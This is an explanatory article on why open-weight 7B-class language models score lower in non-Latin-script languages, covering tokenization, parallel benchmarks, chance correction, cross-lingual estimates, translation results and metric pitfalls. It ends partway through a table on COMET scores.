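# The performance gap between non-Latin and Latin script languages in open-weight 7B-class language models

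## What are scripts, tokens and 7B-class models, and how is a gap between them measured?

Open-weight language models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) usually do worse in Hindi, Thai, Arabic or Amharic than in languages that use the Latin alphabet. The script gap is the difference in a model's score between these two groups of languages on the same task. The term does not imply that script causes the difference. Amharic, for example, has its own script, but it also has far less text online than Spanish and a grammar much further from English, and any of these could lower its score. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on such gaps and concludes that they rarely arise because some languages are harder to model. It attributes most of the difference to developers'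 choices, such as how to split up text and how much of each language to train on. If this is right, better engineering could close much of the gap.

### Script and language

A script is a set of written signs, and many languages can share one. The Unicode Consortium's *Supported Scripts*, the catalogue of writing systems that computers can exchange, had 172 entries by 2025. Hundreds of languages use the Latin script, but almost none besides Korean use Hangul. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali are among the 120 languages that use Devanagari, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Ordinary Japanese prose mixes three scripts and often adds Latin letters as a fourth.

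Languages also change scripts. A political reform in 1928 moved Turkish from Arabic to Latin letters, so it now counts as a Latin-script language, although its grammar has little in common with English.

Serbian is the most useful language for studying the effect of script, because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a simple table converts one into the other without loss. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used this to change the script of a sentence while keeping its words and meaning fixed. Few languages allow such a clean comparison. Hindi and Urdu, for example, are close in everyday speech but differ in vocabulary as well as script. Many South Asians type their languages in Latin letters online, which is called romanization, but there is no single agreed spelling. Because the same language can appear in more than one script, test makers label each version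 of a text with both its language and its script. For example, "eng_Latn" is English in Latin letters and "tir_Ethi" is Tigrinya in the Ethiopic script.

"Non-Latin" is also a loose grouping, so a result for Russian may not hold for Khmer. Cyrillic shares many letter shapes with Greek but, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025), none with Hebrew.

### Tokens, pretraining and instruction tuning

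Before a language model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. Jurafsky and Martin give two reasons against using only whole words. First, Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so even experts disagree about where one ends. Second, new words keep appearing as more text is collected. A tokenizer therefore stores common words whole and builds rare ones from pieces. In English, "water" might be one token and "waterlogged" two or three.

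A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it uses per word. Fertility varies widely between languages because developers build the vocabulary from the most frequent sequences in a sample of text. If a script is rare in that sample, the tokenizer splits its words into small fragments. Tokens can also differ between scripts within one language. Karne found that, with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models, the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a Serbian sentence have no tokens in common.

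Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts its parameters to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, about 2 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 2. This produces a base model, which continues text well but doesn't reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests with suitable answers, and the resulting model usually has "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name. Both stages matter for the script gap, since the pretraining data can include plenty of Thai while the instruction-tuning examples include almost none.

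A high-resource language has a lot of digital text to train on, and a low-resource language has little. The cutoff between them is set by convention. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) sorted its 101 languages by how much text existed in each, and some had fewer than 100,000 sentences paired with an English translation. A language's script does not reliably indicate its resource level. Mandarin, Japanese and Russian are high-resource languages written in non-Latin scripts, while Yoruba and Shona are low-resource languages written in Latin script.

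### The 7B class

"Open-weight" means that anyone can download a model's parameters and run it. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight models and treated 7 to 9 billion parameters as a separate size class because so many popular models fall in that range. This class accounted for 33.8% of all downloads, more than any other.

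Hardware explains much of this. Parameters normally take two bytes each, so a 9-billion-parameter model needs about 18 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, which fits on a single good graphics card. Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, shrinks the model further. According to *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B needs roughly 6 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and so fits on a laptop. Artificial Analysis rated it the strongest model under 10 billion parameters on its release in March 2026, with about twice the score of the best such model from any other developer.

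A model that runs on one machine suits anyone who cannot pay for a large one or cannot send their text to an outside company. Researchers have a further reason, since they can archive the exact parameters, adapt them and rerun an experiment years later, which an online service does not guarantee. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the models that their authors had used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. (The count covers models of every size.)

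The main 7B-class families are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral's models. Google's Gemma also belongs in this group, although Gemma 3 has no model between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Cohere's Aya models have fewer users but are directly relevant to the script gap because Cohere designed them for many languages from the start.

The most downloaded models are older ones. In May 2026 Lambert and Brand counted 152.4 million downloads for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 133.8 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both released in 2024, compared with 63 million for the newer Qwen3-8B. These running totals favour older models and are inflated by automated software tests. Even so, they suggest that studies of 2024 models still describe software that many people run.

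### Parallel tests and their scores

To compare languages, researchers need a parallel test, which contains the same items in every language. The most widely used is FLORES. According to *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), the first FLORES test, from 2019, covered translation between English and two languages, Nepali and Sinhala. It grew to 101 languages and then, through Meta's translation project *No Language Left Behind* (2022), to about 200. FLORES-200 consists of 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikimedia articles, which professionals translated into 204 combinations of language and script. *GlotLID* (2023) counts 196 distinct languages among them. Because every sentence exists in every version, researchers can test translation between any two.

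Two metrics dominate, and both compare the model's translation with a human one:

- chrF measures how many short runs of characters the two translations share.
- spBLEU measures how many short runs of tokens they share, after one multilingual tokenizer has cut up both.

*LingBench++* (2025) uses chrF because it works without a tokenizer, and many FLORES languages have no good one. spBLEU addresses the same problem by using a single tokenizer for all of them, as *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022) explains. Neither metric makes scores fully comparable across scripts. A Chinese character often carries as much meaning as several Latin letters, so a chrF of 40 may not reflect the same translation quality in Chinese as in Spanish. Both metrics are more reliable for comparing two models in the same language.

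The human translations in FLORES also contain errors. Reviewers scored samples of each language out of 100 and required 90 to pass, yet *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) still had to correct the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and Zulu versions. All four use Latin script in FLORES, so these errors would make the script gap look slightly smaller than it is.

*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Belebele, the standard test of reading comprehension, which is built on FLORES passages. It has 900 questions with four options each, in 122 language variants and 29 scripts. The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Every answer is in the passage, so the test requires very little outside knowledge. Four of the authors each answered about 30 of the English questions and averaged 97.6%.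 Seven languages appear in two scripts, including Hindi, Urdu and Bengali in both native and Latin letters.

The usual test of knowledge is MMLU, a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects from law to elementary mathematics. Developers long used machine translations of it to test models in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) produced a better version in 42 languages, with professionals checking 14 of the translations and volunteers contributing to 11. The other 16 are still machine translations, so a wrong answer in those languages may be due to a translation error. People also labelled a sample of the questions, and 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, most often American. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative test, INCLUDE, which collects questions from local exams. It is fairer to local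 knowledge, but the questions differ between languages, so a lower score in Telugu than in French may only mean that the Telugu exam was harder.

Any public test can also leak into a model's training data. The 7.1-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ averaged 43.2% on Belebele, compared with 34.4% for Llama-2-chat 7B, but Bandarkar and colleagues left BLOOMZ out of their analysis because its developers had trained it on FLORES translations.

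### The baseline and the correction for chance

A gap needs something to measure from, and English is the convenient choice. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning that includes open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters, groups its languages by script and reports each group's distance from English. The trouble is that English has far more training text than any other language, so German and Spanish usually trail it as well. A gap from English therefore combines the cost of not being English with any further cost of not using Latin letters. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) avoids this by setting non-Latin languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Japanese against Spanish and Indonesian. (It tests AI agents built on frontier models, which are much larger than the 7B class.)

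An average over other Latin-script languages is the better baseline, as long as the study names the languages. *What Language is This?* (2026) analyses a corpus in which 1,700 of 1,940 language labels belong to Latin-script languages, and most of those must have little text. Including more of these low-text languages lowers the average and makes the script gap look smaller.

Guessing distorts the comparison in another way. Suppose that an invented model scores 70 in English and 40 in Hindi on a four-option test. The raw gap is 30 points, and 40 looks like more than half of 70. But a model that guessed at random would score 25. Above that floor the model has 45 points in English and 15 in Hindi, so it has lost two thirds of its ability. In general, with *c* for the score expected from guessing,

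share of ability kept = (non-Latin score − *c*) / (Latin score − *c*).

Now let the same model score 64 in Spanish, 60 in Indonesian and 32 in Yoruba. The Hindi result stays at 40 throughout, and only the baseline changes:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Gap to Hindi, in points | Ability lost, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70 | 30 | 67% |
| Spanish and Indonesian | 62 | 22 | 59% |
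| Spanish, Indonesian and Yoruba | 52 | 12 | 44% |

The correction also changes the results for real models. On Belebele, Llama-2-chat 7B scored 58.6% in English and averaged 34.1% in all other languages. That average is 58% of its English score before the correction and 27% after it. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Meta has since replaced it. The average also includes Latin-script languages, so it shows a gap from English, not a gap between scripts.

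The correction is approximate because it assumes that a model with no understanding still picks one of the options. A chat model may instead give an answer that is not one of the options, which counts as wrong and can push its score below 25. This happened to the larger Llama-2-chat 70B in around 25 languages when Bandarkar and colleagues gave it machine-translated instructions. Sampling error also matters for scores near 25. With 900 questions, guessing typically scores between about 22 and 28, so a score of 27 in Khmer is not evidence that the model can read Khmer.

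## How large is the gap on reading, knowledge and reasoning tests, and how does it vary by model family?

The gap narrowed considerably between 2023 and 2024, although subtracting one score from another hides this. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, gave Belebele, the reading test with four options per question, to eight open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These were base models, so each prompt began with five solved examples. The table shows accuracy in English and the average over 116 other language versions. The last column corrects for guessing, as above, and gives the share of its English ability that a model keeps in the average other language. (Gaps and shares come from the unrounded scores.)

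| Model | English | 116 other versions | Raw gap | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 41.6% | 27.6% | 14.0 | 15% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 30.3% | 17.9 | 23% |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 77.1% | 36.3% | 40.8 | 22% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 83.9% | 44.6% | 39.3 | 33% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 84.7% | 56.3% | 28.3 | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.9% | 55.3% | 31.6 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 57.1% | 30.6 | 51% |
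| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8% | 70.9% | 20.9 | 69% |

The first two Llama models have the smallest raw gaps in the table, but only because their English reading scores are so low that scores in other languages could not fall much further. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 39 points in English and by an average of 27 points in the other languages. The raw gap therefore grew from 18 points to 31, but the share of English ability kept in the other languages more than doubled.

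The gap varies by model family as well as by generation. Mistral 7B and the first Gemma score within a point of each other in English, but Gemma is 12 points ahead outside English. OLMo, which was trained on especially English-heavy text, has the largest gap in points. Gemma 2 9B scores highest in both columns and has a smaller gap than its predecessor by either measure.

To test knowledge, the same team used a version of MMLU in 33 non-English languages, most of them translated by GPT-3.5. Scores fell from 70.0% in English to 55.8% in the other languages for Gemma 2 9B, from 63.2% to 47.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 59.9% to 42.1% for Mistral 7B and from 45.2% to 32.6% for Llama 2 7B. After the correction, the models kept 69%, 58%, 49% and 38% of their English ability, respectively. All except Gemma 2 kept a larger share on this hard exam than on Belebele, a simple reading test. The most likely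 reason is that most of the exam's 33 languages have plenty of text online, while Belebele's 116 include many with very little.

Both sets of averages again mix Latin and non-Latin languages, and neither includes models released after 2024. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B have come out since then. Artificial Analysis rates Qwen3.5-9B highly overall, but that rating doesn't show whether the model improved as much in its weaker languages as in English.

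### Estimates for 200 languages

Most tests cover a few dozen languages at best. To cover more, Kargaran and colleagues devised MEXA, which estimates how well a model understands a language without asking it questions in that language. A model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and earlier research found that models trained mainly on English seem to handle other languages through English-like representations in their middle layers. If a Tamil sentence and its English translation produce nearly the same internal state, the model should be able to do with the Tamil sentence whatever it can do with the English one.

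For Tamil, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take 100 FLORES sentences in Tamil and the same 100 in English, and run each through the model. At every layer, average the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the sentence's tokens. Later tokens get more weight, because a token's vector can reflect only the text up to that point.
2. Compare every Tamil sentence with every English one by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Call the similarity between Tamil sentence *i* and English sentence *j* *c*ᵢⱼ.
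3. Count sentence *i* as aligned if it and its translation are closer to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language. In symbols, *c*ᵢᵢ must exceed both *c*ᵢⱼ and *c*ⱼᵢ for every other *j*.
4. Take the layer with the largest share of aligned sentences, and multiply that share by the model's English score on Belebele.

The third step matters because in some languages a model produces similar vectors for almost any two sentences, so high similarity between translations is weak evidence that they are aligned. With Gemma 1 7B, raw similarity correlated with measured Belebele scores at 0.77, and MEXA at 0.93. Luck is also unlikely to add much to a MEXA score, since in a random grid of 100 sentences, the chance of five or more counting as aligned is about 1 in 6,000.

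Across all the models, the estimates correlated at 0.91 with measured Belebele accuracy. Shared text explains little of this correlation. The estimates and Belebele both draw on FLORES, which could inflate the figure, but it was still 0.88 when the team used Bible verses for the estimates instead.

The table below gives the estimates for 15 of the 203 language versions, including English. The first row shows each model's English score, which is the baseline.

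| Script | Language | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | English | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Latin | Spanish | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Latin | Indonesian | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Latin | Ilocano | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Latin | Yoruba | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Cyrillic | Russian | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
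| Cyrillic | Kazakh | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Chinese | Mandarin (simplified) | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hangul | Korean | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Arabic | Standard Arabic | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Thai | Thai | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Devanagari | Marathi | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Ethiopic | Amharic | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
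| Khmer | Khmer | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

MEXA estimates use a different scale from accuracy. A model that guesses scores 25% on Belebele but close to 0 on MEXA, so Llama 2's 0.02 for Tamil means it was probably guessing. Kargaran and colleagues give 25 + 75 × estimate as the ideal conversion to a percentage, but this tends to overestimate accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, it predicts an average of 68% over the 116 versions, but the measured average was 57%. The estimates are more reliable for ranking languages than for predicting a score.

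Non-Latin script languages narrowed the gap at different times. Russian and Mandarin already scored close to Spanish in Llama 2, though all three scored low. Arabic came close in Mistral 7B, and Thai and Marathi closed most of their gap in Llama 3.1. Tamil did not do so until Gemma 2, where Amharic, which had barely scored above zero before, closed about half of its gap. Khmer is still far behind.

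The pattern in Llama 2 closely follows its training data. Meta's published list of languages that made up more than 0.005% of that data includes Russian, Chinese and Korean but not Arabic, Thai, Hindi or Turkish. Turkish uses Latin letters, but Llama 2's estimate for it is 0.04, about the same as for Arabic.

Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines, uses a Latin alphabet and has little text online. It scored well above Tamil in Llama 2, 0.17 to 0.02, and still led in Llama 3.1, 0.47 to 0.38. In Gemma 2, Tamil led, 0.78 to 0.61. Kargaran and colleagues observed that among languages with very little text, those in Latin script tend to align better, and suggest that tokenizers handle them better. If so, the advantage is small enough for a later model to reverse.

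FLORES includes a few languages in two scripts, and the Latin version does not always score higher. Gemma 2's estimate for Arabic is 0.91 in Arabic script and 0.29 in Latin script. For Banjar, a language of Indonesian Borneo, it is 0.60 in Latin script and 0.03 in Arabic script. In both cases the model does better with the script that is more common online.

The table also shows that the choice of languages can greatly distort a script gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Spanish and Indonesian as the Latin baseline, the gap is about 0.01 against Russian, Mandarin, Arabic and Thai, but 0.56 against Marathi, Tamil, Amharic and Khmer. If the baseline is Ilocano and Yoruba instead, the second gap disappears too. A study that tests eight or ten languages can therefore report very different script gaps depending on which languages it includes, even if its method has no errors.

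### Measured scores by script

MEXA only estimates scores. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, the spatial reasoning test mentioned earlier, provides measured scores for each language in this size class. It describes rooms and their contents in eight languages and asks questions at six levels of difficulty. Native speakers checked the translations and rewrote any that read unnaturally. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the fifth level, where a model must track where objects are as someone moves them. The averages for pairs of languages give each language equal weight.

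| Language | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.5 | 45.1 | 41.0 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Spanish and German | 31.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 41.1 |
| Mandarin | 35.3 | 35.2 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| Japanese and Korean | 29.6 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 36.6 | 44.9 |
| Thai | 20.3 | 32.6 | 26.1 | 32.7 | 35.4 |
| Arabic | 22.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 26.2 | 37.6 |

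Every non-Latin language looks weak compared with English, but much of the gap goes away when the baseline is Spanish and German. Mandarin is slightly ahead of those two languages in all four models. Its lead is smallest in Qwen, even though Alibaba trained Qwen on a great deal of Chinese. Japanese and Korean are between 1 and 7 points behind Spanish and German. Thai ranges from level with them in Llama 3.1 to 11 points behind in Mistral.

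Arabic is the real outlier, 9 to 15 points behind in every model. Harder questions can't account for much of that. At least three native speakers per language tried a sample of the same material without taking notes, and the Arabic speakers scored only about 3 points below the Spanish and German ones. (With so few people, even that difference may be chance.)

Mistral 7B has the highest English score of the four models, but it scores 22 points lower in Spanish and German, which also use Latin script. Qwen2.5-7B scores 7 points lower in those languages than in English. English scores alone are a poor guide to which of these models to use in Thai or Arabic.

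The paper also averages over all six levels and nine models, though four of the nine are much larger than the 7B class. On average, the Latin group trailed English by 11.3 points, the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group by 10.0, Thai by 20.0, and Arabic by 24.7. Grouping the languages solely by how similarly the models performed in them produced three groups: English, German and Spanish; Chinese, Japanese and Korean; and Arabic and Thai. Arabic and Thai have unrelated scripts and grammars, but the paper suggests that they share thin coverage in the training data.

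Some results at other levels go against the trend. At the sixth level, where a model must list objects and their containers as structured data, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.2 in both Arabic and Thai but only 55.6 in Spanish and 53.2 in German. English scores are also sometimes misleadingly high. On a yes-or-no question about rotation, Qwen2.5-7B was right 90% of the time in English and between 0% and 3% in most other languages. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the paper attributes the English score to an answering habit that happened to be right rather than an understanding of rotation.

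### Mathematics, science and code

Reasoning tests are also hard to interpret because small models may fail them in every language. *BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the same ten tasks in 17 languages, nine of which use non-Latin scripts. On school mathematics, Gemma 2 9B averaged 72.0% across all 17 languages, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B both averaged 63.4%, and Aya Expanse 8B, from Cohere's multilingual family, averaged 50.8%. On expert-level science questions with four options, the four models scored between 23.8% and 27.6%, about what guessing would give, so the science test can't reveal any gap at this model size.

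Huang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5, surprisingly, did better in Korean than in English on the science questions, and they suspect that its training data contained a lot of Korean scientific text. That may be true of the larger versions, but the 7B model averaged only 27.6%, so a lead for any one language could easily be noise.

To measure unevenness, the team calculated the average shortfall from English:

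GAP = average over the 16 other languages of max(English score − score in that language, 0).

The "max" means that a language in which the model beats English counts as zero, so it can't offset a bad result elsewhere. This makes GAP slightly pessimistic, and like any gap from English, it doesn't account for script. Huang and colleagues found that models consistently did better in French and Chinese than in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili. This divide follows resources, since both groups include Latin and non-Latin scripts. Gemma 2 performed fairly evenly across languages on most tasks, although Google hadn't marketed it as multilingual.

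The ranking of model families depends on the test. On older multiple-choice tests of understanding, the order from highest to lowest was Gemma 2 9B, Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On completing Python functions from instructions in 17 languages, the order was Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Aya, with Qwen at 68.2% and Aya at 33.8%. Most of that difference probably reflects Qwen2.5's strength in code rather than its handling of different languages, since an average over 17 languages depends on a model's skill at the task as well as its consistency across languages.

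Later models reason at length before answering, and the first of them at this size did worse in languages other than English. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained Llama 3.1 8B on long chains of reasoning from its much larger R1 model. The resulting model averaged 46.9% in mathematics over the 17 languages, compared with 63.4% for Meta's instruction-tuned version, even though its Python score rose by 10 points. Huang and colleagues noticed that the small reasoning models tended to get stuck repeating themselves when reasoning in languages other than English.

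### How much of the gap comes from the translation?

Nearly all of these tests began in English, so translation errors can look like a gap in the model's ability. BenchMAX gives a rare measure of this effect. Three native speakers corrected every machine translation in most of its tasks, and Huang and colleagues compared models' scores on the corrected versions with their scores on raw Google Translate output. They made this comparison only with models of about 70 billion parameters, but the translation errors are in the questions and would affect a small model too.

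For Llama 3.1 70B, the average rose from 33.7% to 35.8% in science, from 66.9% to 76.2% in following instructions, from 47.8% to 69.7% in completing Python functions, and from 23.0% to 44.3% in choosing the right software tool. Machine translation evidently does little harm to ordinary exam questions, but it does a lot of harm to text that contains code, names that must stay in English, or an instruction to avoid a particular word. So a gap of 20 points on a machine-translated coding test may be mostly due to the translation, while the gaps on translated versions of MMLU are probably inflated by only a few points. The damage could be greater in languages that translation software handles badly, which are often the same ones that models handle badly.

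### Longer texts

Belebele passages are a few sentences long, and the gap widens with longer texts. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) measured this with OneRuler, a test in which models look for a "magic number" in one or more sentences hidden in a book. The test covered 26 languages and texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 points at 128,000. These figures are averages over six models, of which only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are in the 7B class. The Llama models lost the most in low-resource languages.

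Grouping languages by Wikipedia size does not separate them by script, however. Of the four languages the team classed as low-resource, Hindi and Tamil use non-Latin scripts, but Swahili and Sesotho use the Latin one. The results for individual languages are more informative. On texts of 64,000 tokens or more, Polish came first with 88%, Russian was among the best, and English came sixth with 83.9%. Chinese was fourth from the bottom with 62.1%, even though Chinese text is abundant and two of the six models were Qwen models. Kim and colleagues could not explain this, but it means that the good results for Chinese on short texts do not carry over to long ones.

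The comparison depends partly on how text length is defined. Kim and colleagues gave each model the same number of tokens in every language. Qwen's tokenizer used 103,990 tokens for a Tamil document that Google's Gemini encoded in 42,124, so a Tamil text of fixed token length contains much less of the book, which should, if anything, make the search easier. When the team gave all the models identical text, the ranking of languages hardly changed.

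### The same posts in English

All the tests so far compare a model's scores in different languages. Another approach is to translate the same questions into English and see how much the model improves. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, collected social media posts in 20 languages. For each post, a model had to decide whether a given claim that had already been fact-checked was relevant. The posts were real rather than translated from English for the test.

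In the paper, non-Latin languages did not do uniformly worse. The weakest results were in Burmese, Hungarian and the Slavic languages, and several of these use Latin letters. The findings should be applied to 7B-class models with some care, because the one success that the paper names is Arabic on Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. The posts also differed in difficulty from language to language, and some of the differences remained after the team had translated everything into English, so language alone can't explain them.

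Translation removes most of that problem, since each post is compared with itself. The team scored answers by macro F1, which gives equal weight to relevant and irrelevant pairs although only 16% of pairs were relevant. The figures below are averages over the four styles of prompt that they tried both with the original posts and with Google's English translations:

| Model | Original language | English translation | Gain |
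|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65.4 | 70.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4 | 74.5 | 0.1 |

Translating the posts into English barely raised Qwen2.5-7B's score but raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 10 points. Translation loses some meaning, so the true gap between the original languages and English is probably a little larger for both models, and an average over 20 languages can hide a large gap in a few of them. Llama 3.1 8B's gain also depended on the prompt. It was 16 points when the prompt included solved examples and under 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

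## How much wider is the gap in translation and other writing tasks?

Most of the tests so far require a model to choose or find an answer. Writing in a language demands more, and translation is a good way to measure the difference. Translating Gujarati into English mainly tests how well a model reads Gujarati, while translating English into Gujarati tests how well it writes it. Results for four 7B-class models support the claim that writing widens the script gap, although in one of them the gap is small in both directions. Some popular metrics also give badly misleading scores for non-Latin scripts.

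### Into English and out of it

*Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) tested open models in 24 translation directions, mostly on news. The table shows chrF, a character-matching score, for two of the models.

| Language | Script | Gemma 2 9B, into English | Gemma 2 9B, out of English | Llama 3.1 8B, into English | Llama 3.1 8B, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
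| German | Latin | 61.3 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.0 |
| Finnish | Latin | 63.8 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 42.2 |
| Turkish | Latin | 54.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 43.4 |
| Lithuanian | Latin | 51.5 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 28.7 |
| Estonian | Latin | 54.5 | 38.1 | 52.4 | 32.2 |
| Czech | Latin | 54.8 | 36.0 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 66.8 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 46.6 |
| Kazakh | Cyrillic | 47.8 | 36.2 | 32.5 | 0.4 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 60.4 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 43.9 |
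| Gujarati | Gujarati | 59.6 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 7.8 |
| Mandarin | Chinese | 53.4 | 24.8 | 58.6 | 19.5 |

The averages by script below show the gap in each translation direction. Each language counts equally, and Mandarin is left out because chrF scores tend to be low for Chinese even when the translation is good.

| Model | Into English: Latin | Into English: non-Latin | Gap | Out of English: Latin | Out of English: non-Latin | Gap |
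|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 50.2 | 50.9 | −0.7 | 41.1 | 28.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.8 | 58.7 | −1.9 | 47.7 | 46.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7 | 52.1 | 0.5 | 39.7 | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 46.3 | 7.2 | 38.9 | 24.7 | 14.2 |

All four models have a wider gap when translating from English than when translating into it. For Gemma 1 and Llama 3, the gap is 12 to 14 points from English and almost zero into English. The scores for translation into English are more trustworthy because chrF is always applied to English text. However, the test sentences differ between languages, so differences of a few points mean little.

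Gujarati and Kazakh account for all of the writing gap. Llama 3.1 8B averages 45.2 when translating into the remaining non-Latin-script languages, Russian and Bengali, which is better than its 38.9 for the six Latin-script languages. The other three models also do better in Russian and Bengali than in the Latin-script languages. Some Latin-script languages also show a large drop between reading and writing. Gemma 2 loses 19 points in Czech and 16 in Estonian, compared with 18 in Gujarati.

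Llama 3.1 8B's 7-point gap into English probably overstates its trouble with reading, because its output for some languages was far too long, and extra text lowers chrF even when it surrounds a correct translation. Translation edit rate counts the changes needed to turn the output into the human version, per 100 words of that version. The model scored 86 for Bengali but 380 for Kazakh and 471 for Gujarati, and a rate of 471 is possible only if the output is more than four times as long as the human version. On a separate test of literary texts, where the model kept to a normal length, its chrF from Kazakh into English was 41.8, compared with 32.5 on the first test. Its chrF from English into Kazakh on the literary test was only 12.2, so it still has difficulty writing Kazakh.

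### When two metrics contradict each other

In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B's translations from English into Gujarati score far below its translations into German on the ROUGE-L metric (0.012 versus 0.337), but slightly above them on the COMET metric (0.831 versus 0.818).

ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Suppose the human translation is "the river rose in the night" and the model writes "the river rose last night". The shared series is "the river rose night", which covers four of the six words in the human translation and four of the five in the model's. Combining the two proportions gives a score of 0.73.

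To do this, the software must first find the words. Hugging Face's popular version of ROUGE runs code from Google Research, according to the forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*. In another Hugging Face thread, *ROUGE score problem*, a user whose scores were all zero learned that this code's tokenizer removes every non-English character. Even a perfect Gujarati translation therefore scores zero, unless it contains digits or a name in Latin letters. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) reports the same problem with Bengali stories and calls it the "Zero-ROUGE phenomenon". Users can avoid it by supplying a suitable tokenizer, an option that Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* documentation describes for its own version.

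Sayeedi and colleagues do not say which ROUGE software they used, but many of their scores fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B has a higher chrF in Russian than in Finnish (46.6 against 42.2), but a much lower ROUGE-L (0.062 against 0.269). Llama 3.1 70B has a respectable chrF of 52.3 in Gujarati, but a ROUGE-L of only 0.087.

Deleted characters can't explain all of the ROUGE results. On the literary texts, Llama 3.1 8B's ROUGE-L for translation into Russian is 0.530 from English but 0.030 from Kazakh, while chrF falls only from 42.9 to 34.4. Both outputs are in Russian, so the study probably processed the text differently in different runs. Its ROUGE scores are therefore unreliable for comparing scripts.

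COMET is a neural network pretrained on text in many languages and then trained on people's ratings of translations. It takes the original sentence, the model's translation and a human translation, and predicts the rating a person would give, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Because it can score a good paraphrase highly, its scores tend to agree with human ratings more closely than scores from metrics that match words or characters.

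It does not check that a translation is in the right language, however. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, took a commercial system's English-to-Russian translations, which scored 0.853, and replaced them with several kinds of wrong output:

| What COMET scored as a Russian translation | Score |
|---|---|
| The correct Russian translation | 0.853 |
| A translation of the same sentence into Ukrainian | 0.797 |
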